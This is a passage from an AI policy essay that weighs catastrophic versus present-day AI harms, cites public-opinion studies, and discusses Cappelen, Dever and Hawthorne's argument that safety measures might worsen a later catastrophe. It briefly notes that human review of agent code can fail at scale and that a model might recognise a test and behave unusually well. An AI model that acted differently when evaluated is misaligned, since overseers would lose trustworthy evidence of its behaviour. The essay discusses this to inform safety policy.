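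In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong to think concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, both in individual opinion and among the groups that lobby governments. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. One informed observer's opinion can't settle the matter, but he had no obvious reason to want this answer. A commenter on the same page pointed out that the experiments didn't test the opposite worry, that concern about present harms might reduce concern about catastrophe.

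Concern about severe harms seems most likely to distract from other problems when a budget is fixed. If a foundation has $10 million for AI projects and gives $8 million to research on controlling superintelligence, it has $2 million left for everything else. That is a reason to examine how particular funders divide their money, but not to stop discussing severe harms.

### What people fear and what makes them act

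What voters care about also affects which measures governments adopt. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist, which shows how much wording can matter when each theme has only three messages.

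The method shows which messages people prefer but doesn't test whether any of them would make someone sign a petition. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and didn't connect it with politics. Trippenbach and his co-authors also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, though they had no obvious interest in finding that warnings of extinction work badly.

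Although losing control of AI came last, about 60% of people said they were concerned about it in various polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Since these percentages are nearly the same, the difference lies mostly in what people find compelling enough to act on. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that it could cause political chaos. The June survey also found that people ranked AI itself well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. All these polls predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

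Experts disagree about which AI risks should take priority. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power came second with 23.5%. A measure that helps with several of these dangers is therefore much easier to agree on than a ranking of them.

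Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, but it might not. Parents who want protection from manipulative chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing about pathogens or runaway agents. Campaigners could instead persuade parents to support a law like SB 53, but they would have to tell them that its definition of catastrophe excludes most of what parents fear. Audits that cover both how chatbots treat children and what information they can provide about weapons would give parents and people worried about catastrophe something they each want.

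### When a safeguard works only on today's systems

A measure that both camps support can still fail to address the dangers that worry people about more capable AI. Critch and Krueger accept that solving present safety problems, such as those of self-driving cars, may help with later dangers. But they warn that a technique that works on today's systems and fails on stronger ones could create "a false sense of security".

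Suppose a company has people check everything its AI agent writes before anyone uses it. This works while the agent writes short programs that an engineer can understand. If a later agent writes 100,000 lines a day, the engineer may approve code that she hasn't really checked. The company's records would still show that a person had approved everything, and if managers gave the agent more access because of this, the safeguard would have made an accident more likely.

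Critch and Krueger's point doesn't depend on superintelligence, since they think AI could threaten human survival without matching people in general ability. It also isn't a reason to reject safeguards that work now, because fixing a fault in a self-driving car saves lives whatever happens later. The danger comes from treating a successful safeguard as permanent. An auditor can reduce that danger by stating which models and uses a result covers, and by repeating the tests when a developer releases something more capable. SB 53 partly addresses the danger by requiring large developers to review their safety plans at least once a year and publish new risk assessments with each new frontier model. But a repeated test still misleads people if it stops working, for example because the model recognises it and behaves unusually well.

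### When safety allows a worse failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a stranger argument, that safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. They compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would fall from a greater height. Their argument about AI has four premises:

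1. A serious safety failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject, though they think rejecting any of them is surprisingly hard. They exclude ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, from the argument because these don't enable the instruments to become more dangerous.

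Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. One comes from *optimists*, who reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and that near-perfection is very hard to achieve, while a powerful system can do damage in many ways. Even if AI helped with safety, a brief period when the danger was ahead of safety could be enough for a disaster.

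*Mitigators* reject the second premise because people can limit the damage from a failure, as a net does for a fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this sometimes works. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. They doubt anyone could mitigate the worst disasters, because nobody can bring back the dead.

*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Holists agree, but reply that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. A small early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and AI that seems safe might attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

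The value of a safety measure can depend on what happens after the first failure. Suppose that without the measure, an early failure kills 10,000 people, and that with it, the first failure comes later and kills a million. If everyone would stop after the early failure, the measure results in 990,000 more deaths, unless it also makes the later failure unlikely. The chance of that failure would have to be below 1% for the measure to reduce expected deaths. But if developers would carry on after the early failure and cause the larger one anyway, 1,010,000 people die without the measure, compared with a million with it.

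In 2026, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run about six weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that small failures don't stop developers for long. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would probably have much more effect, but it would be monstrous to allow one for that reason. Incident reporting is the shared measure least open to this objection, because people can learn about the danger from reports of much smaller failures, before anyone dies.

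The argument also has little force against someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because that person rejects the first premise. It is a bigger problem for people who think disaster is almost certain. If they accept the argument, they have a reason to prefer limits on training to the audits and evaluations that sceptics could also support, because limits keep AI less capable, so a failure would do less damage.
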